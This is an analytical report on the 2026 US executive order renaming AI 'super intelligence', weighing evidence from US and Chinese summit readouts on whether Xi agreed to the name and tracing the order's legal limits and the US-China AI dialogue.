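At least three explanations fit what both governments published. Xi may have agreed to use the name, and the ministry may have softened its account afterwards. He may have only been polite, and the White House may have reported this as agreement. Or the Chinese side may have accepted only that the Americans would use the name in their own documents, and the White House may have described this too broadly.

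The ministry is unlikely to have softened a real promise on its own initiative. Wang Yi took part in the formal talks, so the ministry had a first-hand account of them, and Chinese diplomats do not overrule Xi. If Xi did agree, he must have changed his mind by Saturday afternoon, or his officials must have persuaded him that he had conceded too much. That can happen when a leader hears an unfamiliar term through an interpreter, but there is no direct evidence that it happened here.

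The politeness explanation fits well with Trump's phrase "seemed to like" and the absence of the name from any Chinese text. It also explains why the ministry did not simply deny the claim. Trump and Xi had two more meetings planned that year, and a public correction would have embarrassed Trump over something China could easily ignore.

The matching English texts are the best evidence that the two sides reached a limited understanding about American usage. Officials who had settled on the same sentence about the AI talks, down to "risks and benefits", must have noticed that they were using different names for the subject, and they could quickly have agreed to keep both. This is compatible with the politeness explanation, because Xi could have been polite on Thursday and the officials could have arranged the two versions on Friday.

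Later conduct should help to separate the three.

| If this is what happened | China's own documents would have | In texts that both governments issue | If Washington repeated the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi agreed and the ministry softened it | 超级智能 or "SI" at least occasionally, most likely in texts about the US | China would accept "SI" in the English | American officials would press China to keep its word |
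| Xi was polite and the White House overstated it | 人工智能 and "AI" | The name would cause an argument, or the two sides would avoid it | American officials would have no details to add, and Chinese officials would change the subject |
| China accepted only American usage | 人工智能 and "AI", with the American term in quotation marks | The two sides would print both names, or each would issue its own version | Chinese officials would say again that they respect the American term |

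China's own documents can test only the first explanation, that Xi made a real promise. Continued use of 人工智能 would count against a promise, but it would not show whether there was a limited understanding about American usage or Xi was only being polite. A single English text that both governments had to approve, such as a joint report on the November talks or an operating procedure for the incident channel, would be more useful for telling those two apart. Officials who already had an arrangement could write such a text without much trouble, whereas officials who had only their presidents' small talk to go on would have to negotiate the name from the beginning.

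## How American and Chinese accounts of earlier summits differed

Trump and Xi's meeting in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 is the best precedent for judging the White House's claim about the name. The two governments also published separate accounts of that meeting, which can now be checked against more than six months of later events. The White House said Xi had agreed to several things that Chinese officials did not mention. China confirmed one of them, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, within days, but it appears never to have confirmed another, a shared goal of ridding North Korea of nuclear weapons.

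### The two accounts of the Beijing summit

The governments issued no joint statement in May. In *A Summit of Equals*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS, trade specialist William Reinsch says this has become normal in recent years. China released its account in stages. Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke to reporters on the last evening of the summit (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry described the trade results the next day (*MOFCOM Spokesperson Answers Reporters' Questions on Initial Outcomes*, 2026) and added details on 20 May. The White House published its fact sheet on 17 May.

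| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese statements, 15–20 May | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strategic stability" | The leaders agreed to build it | The leaders agreed to build it | Both governments repeated the phrase in September |
| Boards of Trade and Investment | The leaders chartered them | The two sides agreed to establish them | Both began work at the September summit |
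| Boeing | China approved the purchase of 200 aircraft | China confirmed the number on 20 May | A Chinese airline ordered 50 in November |
| Farm goods | China will buy at least $17 billion a year | Trade will expand; no amount | China does not appear to have confirmed the amount |
| Rare earths | China will address American concerns | China's export controls are lawful | China still restricts some exports |
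| Iran | The leaders agreed on no nuclear weapon and no tolls | China wants talks and an open Strait of Hormuz | China's September list included both American points |
| North Korea | The leaders confirmed a shared goal of denuclearization | China's position is consistent | In September the White House said only that the leaders had discussed it |
| Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way | Not mentioned | The two sides agreed in principle to discuss them | Both governments reported progress in September |
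| Government talks on AI | Not mentioned | The leaders agreed to start them | Officials held them on 20 September |

Some of the gaps are small. NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* quotes Gabriel Wildau, a China analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, as saying that the two versions had "minor inconsistencies" on farm goods, tariffs and rare earths, which he did not consider significant. He thought China had left out the $17 billion figure because it wanted to be seen buying what it needed rather than meeting an arbitrary target. China also had a more general reason to omit figures, because it is harder to accuse a government of missing a number it has not published.

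### The Boeing order

Trump announced the Boeing deal to reporters on his flight home on 15 May, and Boeing confirmed the order for 200 aircraft later that day (Yamat, 2026, *Trump and Boeing say China agreed to buy 200 aircraft*). At first, a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement mentioned aircraft purchases without a number, and the Foreign Ministry did not confirm the figure of 200 when asked, according to a German news agency story carried by Bernama. On 20 May the Commerce Ministry confirmed the number. It also said that the United States would guarantee China enough engines and spare parts (CGTN, 2026), a point the White House had left out.

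The first firm order seems to have come on 24 November, when Xiamen Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing 737 MAX 8 jets for delivery from 2031 to 2034. According to AsiaOne's *China Southern orders 50 jets in Boeing's biggest China deal* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies understood these to be part of the promised 200, but the parent company's filing does not say so. The deal still needs approval from shareholders and the Chinese authorities. The American claim was right about the promise, and China has probably signed orders for about a quarter of the jets.

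Trump himself had claimed more than the White House put in its fact sheet. He said China had reserved the right to buy as many as 750 aircraft, but the fact sheet listed only 200. He also told reporters that he had raised nuclear arms control with Xi and got "a very positive response", though he did not want to say that anybody had committed to anything (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). The fact sheet has no item on Chinese or American nuclear weapons.

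In May, White House staff twice left out something Trump had said about Xi's intentions, but in September they changed "seemed to like" to "agreed". They may have had better grounds in September, such as a clearer answer from Xi than Trump's post conveyed. They also had much less time, since they published the September fact sheet on the last night of the visit and the May one two days after Trump left Beijing.

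### Rare earths and North Korea

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. In May the White House wrote that China would address American concerns about shortages, naming yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. China's main accounts of the summit did not mention the subject. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* attributes the omission to China's wish to keep its flexibility and bargaining power. The Commerce Ministry addressed the subject on 20 May, when it defended China's export controls and offered to help create "favorable conditions" for cooperation between companies.

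The White House had already overstated a Chinese concession on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, it announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on them. China suspended the controls it had announced that month for one year. It kept its April 2025 controls, which require exporters to get a license for each sale of seven other elements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of the four minerals the White House named in May, yttrium and scandium, are covered by those earlier controls, which it had said China would effectively eliminate. American companies were still reporting trouble getting supplies in March 2026, the US trade representative acknowledged, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S.–China Trade Talks in Paris*.

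The dispute continued after the Beijing summit. Bessent raised rare earths and farm purchases with Vice Premier He Lifeng on 30 July and said Washington expected China to keep its commitments, according to Transport Topics' *U.S.-China call lays groundwork for upcoming Trump-Xi meeting*. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November China extended the suspension of the newer controls by only two months. The American claims had some basis, but China's concessions were narrower and more temporary than the White House had suggested.

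The White House also wrote that Trump and Xi had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea". The next day, a CCTV reporter read this out at a briefing by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and asked, "Can you confirm this statement?" The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, neither confirmed nor denied it. He said that China's policy on the Korean Peninsula kept its "continuity and consistency" and that China wanted a political settlement. The exchange appears in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2026* (2026).

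*Trump, Xi Said Committed to North Korea Denuclearization* (Davenport, 2026) notes that China had been stressing denuclearization less in its recent statements. Xi had a good opportunity to mention the goal when he met Kim Jong-un in Pyongyang on 8 June. According to The Korea Times (2026), there were no reports that he did, and the US State Department repeated the American version a few hours later without adding any detail. Xi may still have said something in May that Trump could fairly take as agreement, since China voted for UN resolutions that require North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. But his government was unwilling to repeat it in public.

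### The AI talks that China announced first

China made the first formal announcement on AI. On 19 May Guo said the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to an AFP report carried by The Standard. The White House fact sheet, published two days earlier, does not mention AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement.

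American officials had talked about the idea informally. During the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Trump was less definite. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed limits on AI, but that it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails to a competitor. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports both interviews.

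The White House was still noncommittal in September. When sources told Reuters that the talks would take place mid-month, a White House official replied that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September", as quoted in GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*. Bessent and He Lifeng then discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The official may have given that answer because 20 September is not strictly mid-month, or because the meeting was formally about trade.

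The lack of a White House announcement in May was therefore no reason to dismiss the Chinese one. Governments leave things out of their lists for many reasons, and the White House fact sheet was mostly about what American workers, farmers and companies would gain. China's silence about "super intelligence" likewise does not prove that Xi rejected the term. But American officials had already described the AI talks in interviews, whereas no Chinese official is known to have said that Xi would use Trump's term.

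### "Constructive strategic stability"

The two governments did adopt one new term together in May, when both wrote that they would build a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability". The Asia Group treats this as Xi's phrase, which the White House took up. Junmin Wang, a sociologist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum*, adds that the US government had been using "strategic stability" since February. Xi's side may therefore have expanded an expression the Americans already liked.

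In the Cold War, strategic stability meant that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could gain by attacking first, because the other would still be able to destroy it in return. An essay posted by Fudan University distinguishes the new Chinese idea from this, since it depends on cooperation and on managing differences rather than on nuclear arsenals. Wang Yi gave it four parts:

- "positive" stability, in which the two countries mainly cooperate
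- "healthy" stability, in which they keep competition within limits
- "constant" stability, in which they manage their differences and keep policy steady
- "lasting" stability, in which they avoid conflict and war

He said the last of these required both sides to respect each other's "core interests" and abide by the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, which set the terms of their relations, including over Taiwan.

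The White House gave no definition. It added only "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", which sounds like trade language, and did not mention Taiwan. Liu argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that Washington wanted economic calm while Beijing wanted political caution, especially over Taiwan.

If Trump signed the $14 billion weapons sale to Taiwan then awaiting his approval, Chinese officials could say that he had broken his promise of strategic stability by ignoring a core interest. American officials could quote the same words and reply that he had promised fair trade and fewer crises, and that the sale affected neither.

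So even if Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence", he and Trump might have meant different things by it. The White House adopted Xi's phrase, using it in its own voice in a fact sheet two days after the summit. China has not done the same with Trump's name for AI, although its officials wrote about the same talks and the same incident channel.

### What Biden and Xi agreed about AI

Two earlier agreements about AI are better documented on both sides. In November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House account said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) explains that the Chinese account was vaguer and listed AI with other subjects for cooperation, such as drug control. The Chinese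 account confirmed the talks but did not tie them to safety.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) names Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center as the American leaders and lists six Chinese government and party bodies. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American limits on chip exports. The meeting produced no joint statement or common project. The two governments had held the talks they agreed to, but the vague wording of 2023 had not settled the purpose of those talks.

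Biden and Xi affirmed at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this commitment in their accounts of the meeting, so Xi's agreement to it is not in question. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had until then resisted saying this publicly. Outsiders can't easily check whether either country keeps the commitment, since that would require access to its nuclear command systems.

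### How often the one-sided claims held

China did not fully confirm five of the American claims in the table when the White House made them. It later confirmed the number of Boeing aircraft and endorsed the two points on Iran, although Xi may not have agreed to the Iran points until September. It does not appear to have confirmed the amount of farm purchases, a specific promise on rare earths or the goal for North Korea. The two Chinese claims that the White House left out, on tariffs and AI talks, proved correct.

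Two of the five White House claims held up, or three counting the temporary relief on rare earths. Five cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, but they do rule out assuming that a claim made only by the White House is probably invented, or that China will eventually confirm it.

The claim about the name is more like the North Korean claim than the one about the Boeing order. Boeing could confirm its own sale, and an airline could later sign a contract. The evidence for the other two claims is mostly one president's understanding of what the other said, followed by a Chinese answer that avoided the point. China is usually vague about trade to protect its bargaining power and to avoid setting a target it might miss, but these reasons apply much less to a word. If Xi had agreed to use the name, confirming this would have caused his government little trouble at the time, apart from some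 awkwardness at home.

Trade officials met in South Korea on 13 May to prepare the Beijing results and went on negotiating the details afterwards. But Trump did not announce the name until 22 September, two days before his talks with Xi, so officials had very little time to negotiate it. The record from May may therefore make the September claim look more reliable than it is. Records of earlier meetings also cannot show what Xi said when Trump raised the name with him.

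## The US order that made the term official

Four days after the White House said that Xi had agreed to the name "super intelligence", Trump signed an executive order requiring US government agencies to use it. The order's text is published, so there is little doubt about whom it binds. It covers most of what federal agencies will write from now on, but it did not change any statute and does not require anything of China.

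### Who must use the name

The law firm Wiley (2026) confirms in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order is number 14434. The White House posted the official text, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), at 5:17 pm Washington time on 29 September, and the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, printed it on 2 October.

The order's main instruction is that the executive branch "shall use the terms 'Super Intelligence' and 'SI'" in place of the old ones, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page that tracks the order. The executive branch consists of the departments and agencies under the president, from the State Department to NASA, but not Congress or the courts. Agencies must follow the instruction to the "maximum extent permitted by law", and Wiley explains that it applies only to future documents.

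| Kind of text | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| New official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents | "Super Intelligence" or "SI" |
| Statutes | No change |
| Regulations, contracts and grants that already exist | No change, unless an agency or Congress makes one later |
| Earlier presidential orders and technical documents | No change |
| State laws, company documents and news reports | Nothing, because the order is addressed only to federal agencies |

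The order sets no deadline for agencies to switch, so an agency whose website still says "AI" has not missed one, as Inside the Suits points out.

The same sentence of the order adds that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". It is unclear what this means in practice. Suppose a journalist asks an agency for its "AI contracts" under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. The agency could not lawfully ignore the request over its wording, because the act requires agencies to look for any records that a request reasonably describes, and the order applies only as far as the law permits. An official might still call them "SI contracts" in the reply.

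### Why the legal definition of AI stayed the same

The order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That definition, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans have set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

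Even a spam filter meets every part of this definition, because people set its objective and its predictions change what appears in an inbox. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so the term "super intelligence" doesn't require one either.

This fits badly with the order's reason for the new name. The passage Giella quotes describes "today's frontier systems", meaning the most capable models available, as doing much more than imitating or automating parts of human intelligence. That may be true of a model that proves theorems, but the order applies the name to every system that meets the old definition, including a great many that only imitate or automate parts of human intelligence.

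Congress wrote the definition into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The act was part of a large defense law that took effect on 1 January 2021, according to the legal database CounselStack. Trump had vetoed the defense law for reasons unrelated to AI, but Congress overrode the veto.

Only Congress can amend a statute. Both houses must pass a bill, and the president must then sign it, or two-thirds of each house must vote to override his veto. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives the president no power "to enact, to amend, or to repeal statutes". Lawyers analyzing an earlier order on AI explain on the legal website JD Supra that an executive order does not itself create law and mainly directs federal agencies.

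A year earlier, Trump also could not rename the Department of Defense by order alone, because a statute sets its name. In September 2025 he instead ordered it to use "Department of War" as a secondary title and gave its secretary 60 days to recommend how to make the change permanent, including through legislation. Under the order on super intelligence, agencies similarly use the new name immediately, and an official drafts the legal change for later.

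### A worked example: a notice from NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops voluntary standards for AI. Wiley reports that soon after the order, NIST said on its website that it was working to add "super intelligence" to its communications. The 2020 act requires NIST to develop, and periodically update, a voluntary framework for managing the risks of "trustworthy artificial intelligence systems".

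A single notice could use both names for the same technology. If NIST asked for comments on revising that framework, it would have to write "SI" in the notice's title and text, because the notice would be a new document and not a statute. NIST would also have to cite the law that gives it the task, and any accurate quotation from that law would use "artificial intelligence". The existing framework could keep "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, since the order does not require agencies to alter documents they have already issued.

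The order covers even software that nobody would call super in the everyday sense, such as a program that sorts job applications. The program makes recommendations in pursuit of an objective that people have set, so it is artificial intelligence under the statute and super intelligence under the order. Congress gave NIST a duty concerning AI systems, and the order did not narrow that duty, so NIST could not exclude the program for being less capable than the new name suggests.

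Federal law has a second definition of AI, from a 2018 defense act, which several later laws and government policies use. It begins with "any artificial system" that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances. The order ties super intelligence only to the 2020 definition. If an agency wrote "SI" in a notice under a law that uses the 2018 definition, the term would officially refer to a slightly different set of systems than the law covers, so a careful lawyer would add a sentence stating which definition applied.

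Organizations outside the government will have the same difficulty. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey expects them to see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their own policies still use "AI". The two terms may refer to the same systems in some of these texts but not others.

### The 60-day task

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. The deadline was Saturday 28 November. According to Dickey, Kratsios had to submit draft legislation on the definition, consider changes to the statutes that now refer to AI, and identify any further action the president should take. The draft was to go to Trump, who would then need Congress to pass it.

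Kratsios had at least two ways to do this. He could keep the 2020 definition and propose that Congress replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever it occurs. This would be tedious but would change little, apart from awkward cases such as the 2018 definition, which uses "artificial" to explain what AI is. Or he could define super intelligence as something more capable than ordinary AI, which would match the order's praise for frontier systems. Congress would then have to decide whether each existing rule and research program should apply to all AI or only to the most capable kind.

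Wiley thinks any new definition is likely to be based on the points Kratsios made in a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He spoke about economic growth, the testing of models and the danger that new international bodies might hold the technology back. These points may well influence the policies that go with the definition, but they don't help much in deciding which machines it should cover.

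Kratsios does not appear to have published a proposal. Inside the Suits listed it as still due on 8 November, and Giella, writing on 6 December, gives only the old definition. The order only required Kratsios to send the proposal to the president, so he may have delivered it privately and on time.

Trump was promising much more than a definition. Inside the Suits records a 27 October post in which he wrote that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else". The day after Kratsios's deadline, Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) reported a similar promise. Trump could give agencies stricter instructions with another order. He almost certainly could not make newspapers or private citizens use the name, because the First Amendment protects their choice of words. State governments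 are also free to ignore it, and the day after Trump signed the order, California's governor told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

The definition also matters for the agreement with China. The American account of the summit refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese account to "AI incidents", but both currently involve the same technology because the order gives the two terms the same meaning. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, the incident channel could cover only the most powerful systems in Washington's documents but every kind of AI in Beijing's.

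### The accord with six companies

On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the accord was separate from the order, which followed a White House summit with technology executives. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

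*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the six who signed the accord: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House's SI Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced in October, has since followed up by giving developers of frontier models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

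These signatures are much better evidence of agreement than anything published about Xi, because each executive signed a document with "Super Intelligence" in its title. But this shows only that they accepted the term in that document. Signing it doesn't oblige Google or OpenAI to rename their products, and the executives had good reasons to sign that were unrelated to the term, such as staying on good terms with a government that might otherwise regulate them.

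### Xi's absence from the order, and its limits abroad

The order does not appear to mention Xi's agreement. According to Stanciuc, the only consultation it cites is a Truth Social poll in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The reasons Giella quotes from the order are about American innovators and what their systems can do. No published account of the order's fact sheet mentions Xi either. Stanciuc writes that the fact sheet argues that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

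The order's omission of Xi is only weak evidence against the White House's claim about him. A president can tell his own agencies which words to use without a foreign leader's consent, so the order had no legal need to mention Xi. But Trump had said at the United Nations that he hoped the world's documents would adopt the name. If his staff believed that the leader of the other major AI power had just promised to use it, the order was an obvious chance to say so.

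The order's fact sheet is more useful as evidence of how White House staff handled the name. Inside the Suits notes that it refers to the previous administration's "SI policies", though Joe Biden's officials called them AI policies. The fact sheet also renames a March 2026 policy framework but keeps the original title of "America's AI Action Plan". The staff were therefore willing to apply Trump's term to the work of people who had never used it. They could easily have done the same to the talks with China four days earlier, so the name "SI Dialogue" is very weak evidence of what Chinese officials had accepted.

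The order binds American agencies because the president supervises them and can dismiss senior officials who disregard his instructions. He has no such authority over Chinese ministries, but Xi could give them a similar instruction. China also has a national committee that approves the Chinese names of scientific terms for use in research, teaching and publishing. Neither Xi nor the committee appears to have issued anything that replaces 人工智能 with 超级智能 as the Chinese word for AI. The two governments also haven't published a joint text that commits China to using "super intelligence" in English.

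The order could still affect China indirectly, through documents the two governments draft together. Wiley's list of exemptions does not include diplomatic documents, so American officials drafting an English operating procedure for the incident channel would probably have to call it a channel for "SI incidents". Chinese officials would have no such instruction. If the two sides then printed both names or issued separate versions, that would be weaker evidence of an understanding reached at the summit than it would have been before the order, because American officials now have a reason to insist on the name whatever Xi said.

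## What the two governments have done and written since

Since the summit, American officials have called the technology "SI" and Chinese officials have kept calling it 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI. China's account of the presidents' next meeting, in November, uses the new name in reporting Trump's remarks and the old one in reporting Xi's. The two governments' talks on AI have made little visible progress. As of mid-November, the next exchange had yet to take place and the incident channel was unfinished.

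A government's choice of words can show whether it acts as if it had agreed to the name, but not what Xi said at the White House, because a government can break a promise or adopt a word without having promised anything. American usage is almost no evidence about Xi, since Trump's order requires officials to use the name. The useful evidence is what Chinese officials write when they are free to use either term.

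### Which name each government used

The table is a selection of statements made after 26 September, the day the Foreign Ministry gave its answer. In each one, an official or a Chinese state news outlet named the technology while discussing the renaming or relations between the two countries. Because the table is selective, the number of rows for each side isn't meaningful.

The table leaves out reporters' paraphrases because news outlets often change the term. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, uses "artificial intelligence" in its own sentences and "SI" in quotations from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrases him as referring to incidents involving AI, which doesn't show that he used the term "AI" himself.

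| Date (2026) | Issuer or speaker | Language | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September | China's Commerce Ministry, on the trade talks | Chinese | 人工智能 |
| 5 October | CCTV, state broadcaster | Chinese | 人工智能 and "AI"; 超级智能 in quotation marks for the American name |
| 10 November | Bessent, speech in New York | English | "SI" |
| 16 November | Mao Ning, Foreign Ministry spokesperson | Chinese | 人工智能 |
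| 19 November | Xinhua, reporting Xi's remarks | Chinese and English | 人工智能; "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| 19 November | Xinhua, reporting Trump's remarks | Chinese and English | 超级智能; "super intelligence" |
| 20 November | Bessent, interview with CNBC | English | "SI" |
| 20 November | White House website, menu above a fact sheet | English | "SI", with "AI" in one link |
| 28 November | Trump, post on Truth Social | English | "SUPER, not Artificial" |

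The only "AI" in the American rows is in the website menu above the White House's *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), the fact sheet on Trump's November trip to the Philippines and China. The menu lists "Lead the World in SI" among the president's priorities, but further down it links to a government site that still has "AI" in its name. The order set no deadline for changing existing names, so this is hardly a lapse. Trump's officials have been more consistent than Trump, who slipped back into "AI" during the speech that introduced the new name.

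On the Chinese side, 超级智能 ("super intelligence") appears only as the American name or in Trump's reported remarks. CCTV's program *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* ("World Weekly: a turning point for Chinese and American AI?", 2026) puts it in quotation marks when describing Trump's order, then goes back to 人工智能 and "AI" for the rest. Mao's remarks, which China News Service published as *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026), were about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She called 人工智能 the common wealth of all humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups. She made this complaint about American policy three days before Trump met Xi and did not use Trump's term, though an official who wanted to please him could have.

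### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they held hands and hugged briefly, but that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", 2026), was online by 4:20 that afternoon. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") and keep it under human control. In the next paragraph, Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and 超级智能 ("super intelligence"). The English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026),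 also uses the old name in Xi's remarks and the new one in Trump's. Neither version puts the new name in quotation marks or explains it.

Xinhua's account of the September talks quoted Trump using the ordinary Chinese term for AI, 人工智能. Between the September and November meetings, China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, and Trump made the name official. Chinese officials probably then decided to translate his term literally. Alternatively, Trump may have said "AI" in September and "super intelligence" in November, and both accounts may be accurate.

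In either case, the November account uses 超级智能 but does not attribute it to Xi. If Xi had agreed in September to say "super intelligence", a meeting with Trump would have been the most obvious place to say it. He may have said it there, and an editor may have changed it back to 人工智能. But an editor would do that only if 人工智能 was still the correct term for China's leader to use, which would be odd if Xi had decided otherwise two months earlier.

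This is fairly strong evidence against the explanation that Xi made a real promise and his ministry then softened it. It does little to distinguish between the other two explanations, that Xi was only being polite or that China accepted the name for American use only.

The White House does not seem to have pressed China on the subject. In the published report of his CNBC interview, Bessent uses "SI" himself but does not claim that Xi does. On 28 November, Trump complained that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal wouldn't use the name, but he did not mention the Chinese ministries that had avoided it just as firmly. He may have been sparing Xi because they were due to meet again in December. Still, if Trump believed he had Xi's promise, he might have been expected to mention it.

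### A new American claim about military AI

In his CNBC interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent made another one-sided claim about an agreement with Xi. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AsiaOne reports. He called this one of the trip's major achievements and said competition between the two countries would not affect it.

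Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. The closest it comes is Xi's general remark about human control, which he had also made in September. A short BigGo Finance item, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), says the two leaders agreed on minimum safety measures. This may be the same understanding, but the item is a much weaker source than Reuters.

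As with the name, an American official reported a more specific agreement than the Chinese account contains. This claim is easier to believe than the one about the name. Xi has never publicly expressed any interest in renaming AI, but he had already agreed with Biden in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. Extending it to all major military operations would be a large step, but in a direction Xi has publicly supported.

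It is less clear what the agreement would require. Bessent said no major operation should start "without a human being involved". CCTV's program retells a CNN report that shows how little this might mean. A US military intelligence analyst used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo of a merchant ship on the high seas, and the ship was reported as carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to intercept and board it when an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that AI had helped to produce the report. Humans were involved throughout, but they still came close to acting on the chatbot's mistake before the officer's check prevented it.

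### Whether the SI Dialogue met by November

Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead the talks on AI, according to *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), a Chinese Commerce Ministry official's explanation of the September trade negotiations. The ministry published it a few days after the September announcements, which did not specify who would take part. Their teams held the first round of AI talks during those negotiations and agreed to hold the next before the end of November.

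This makes it less likely that Yonhap was right to suppose the "next exchange" meant the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. It also explains why the subject kept coming up in trade news. The same two men negotiate tariffs and discuss the risks of AI, so a quarrel over chips or coal could easily delay both sets of talks.

The Commerce Ministry still calls the talks the "AI dialogue". Sputnik quoted Bessent as calling them "a new dialogue with China on SI" in his 10 November speech, and explained "SI" as "superintelligence", the older technical term.

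Bessent described some of the agenda in the same speech, at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the two sides would discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight. So the talks seem to be mostly about the most capable systems.

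Chinese officials were less forthcoming. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026), an item on the financial site Wallstreetcn. She presumably meant the Commerce Ministry, which had already described a first round in September.

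He Lifeng, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke by video on 6 November. CCTV's report of the call, *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026), covers trade and China's objections to recent American restrictions, and does not mention AI. The report is only a paragraph long, so the three may still have discussed AI, but China did not present the call as a round of the dialogue.

On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the exchange as still to come. Two days later, He attended the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent was also on the trip. They could have held a round of talks there, or the two governments could have decided to count the presidents' conversation about AI as one. But neither Xinhua's account nor the report of Bessent's interview describes any part of the visit as a session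 of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the governments met their deadline and, if they did, who attended.

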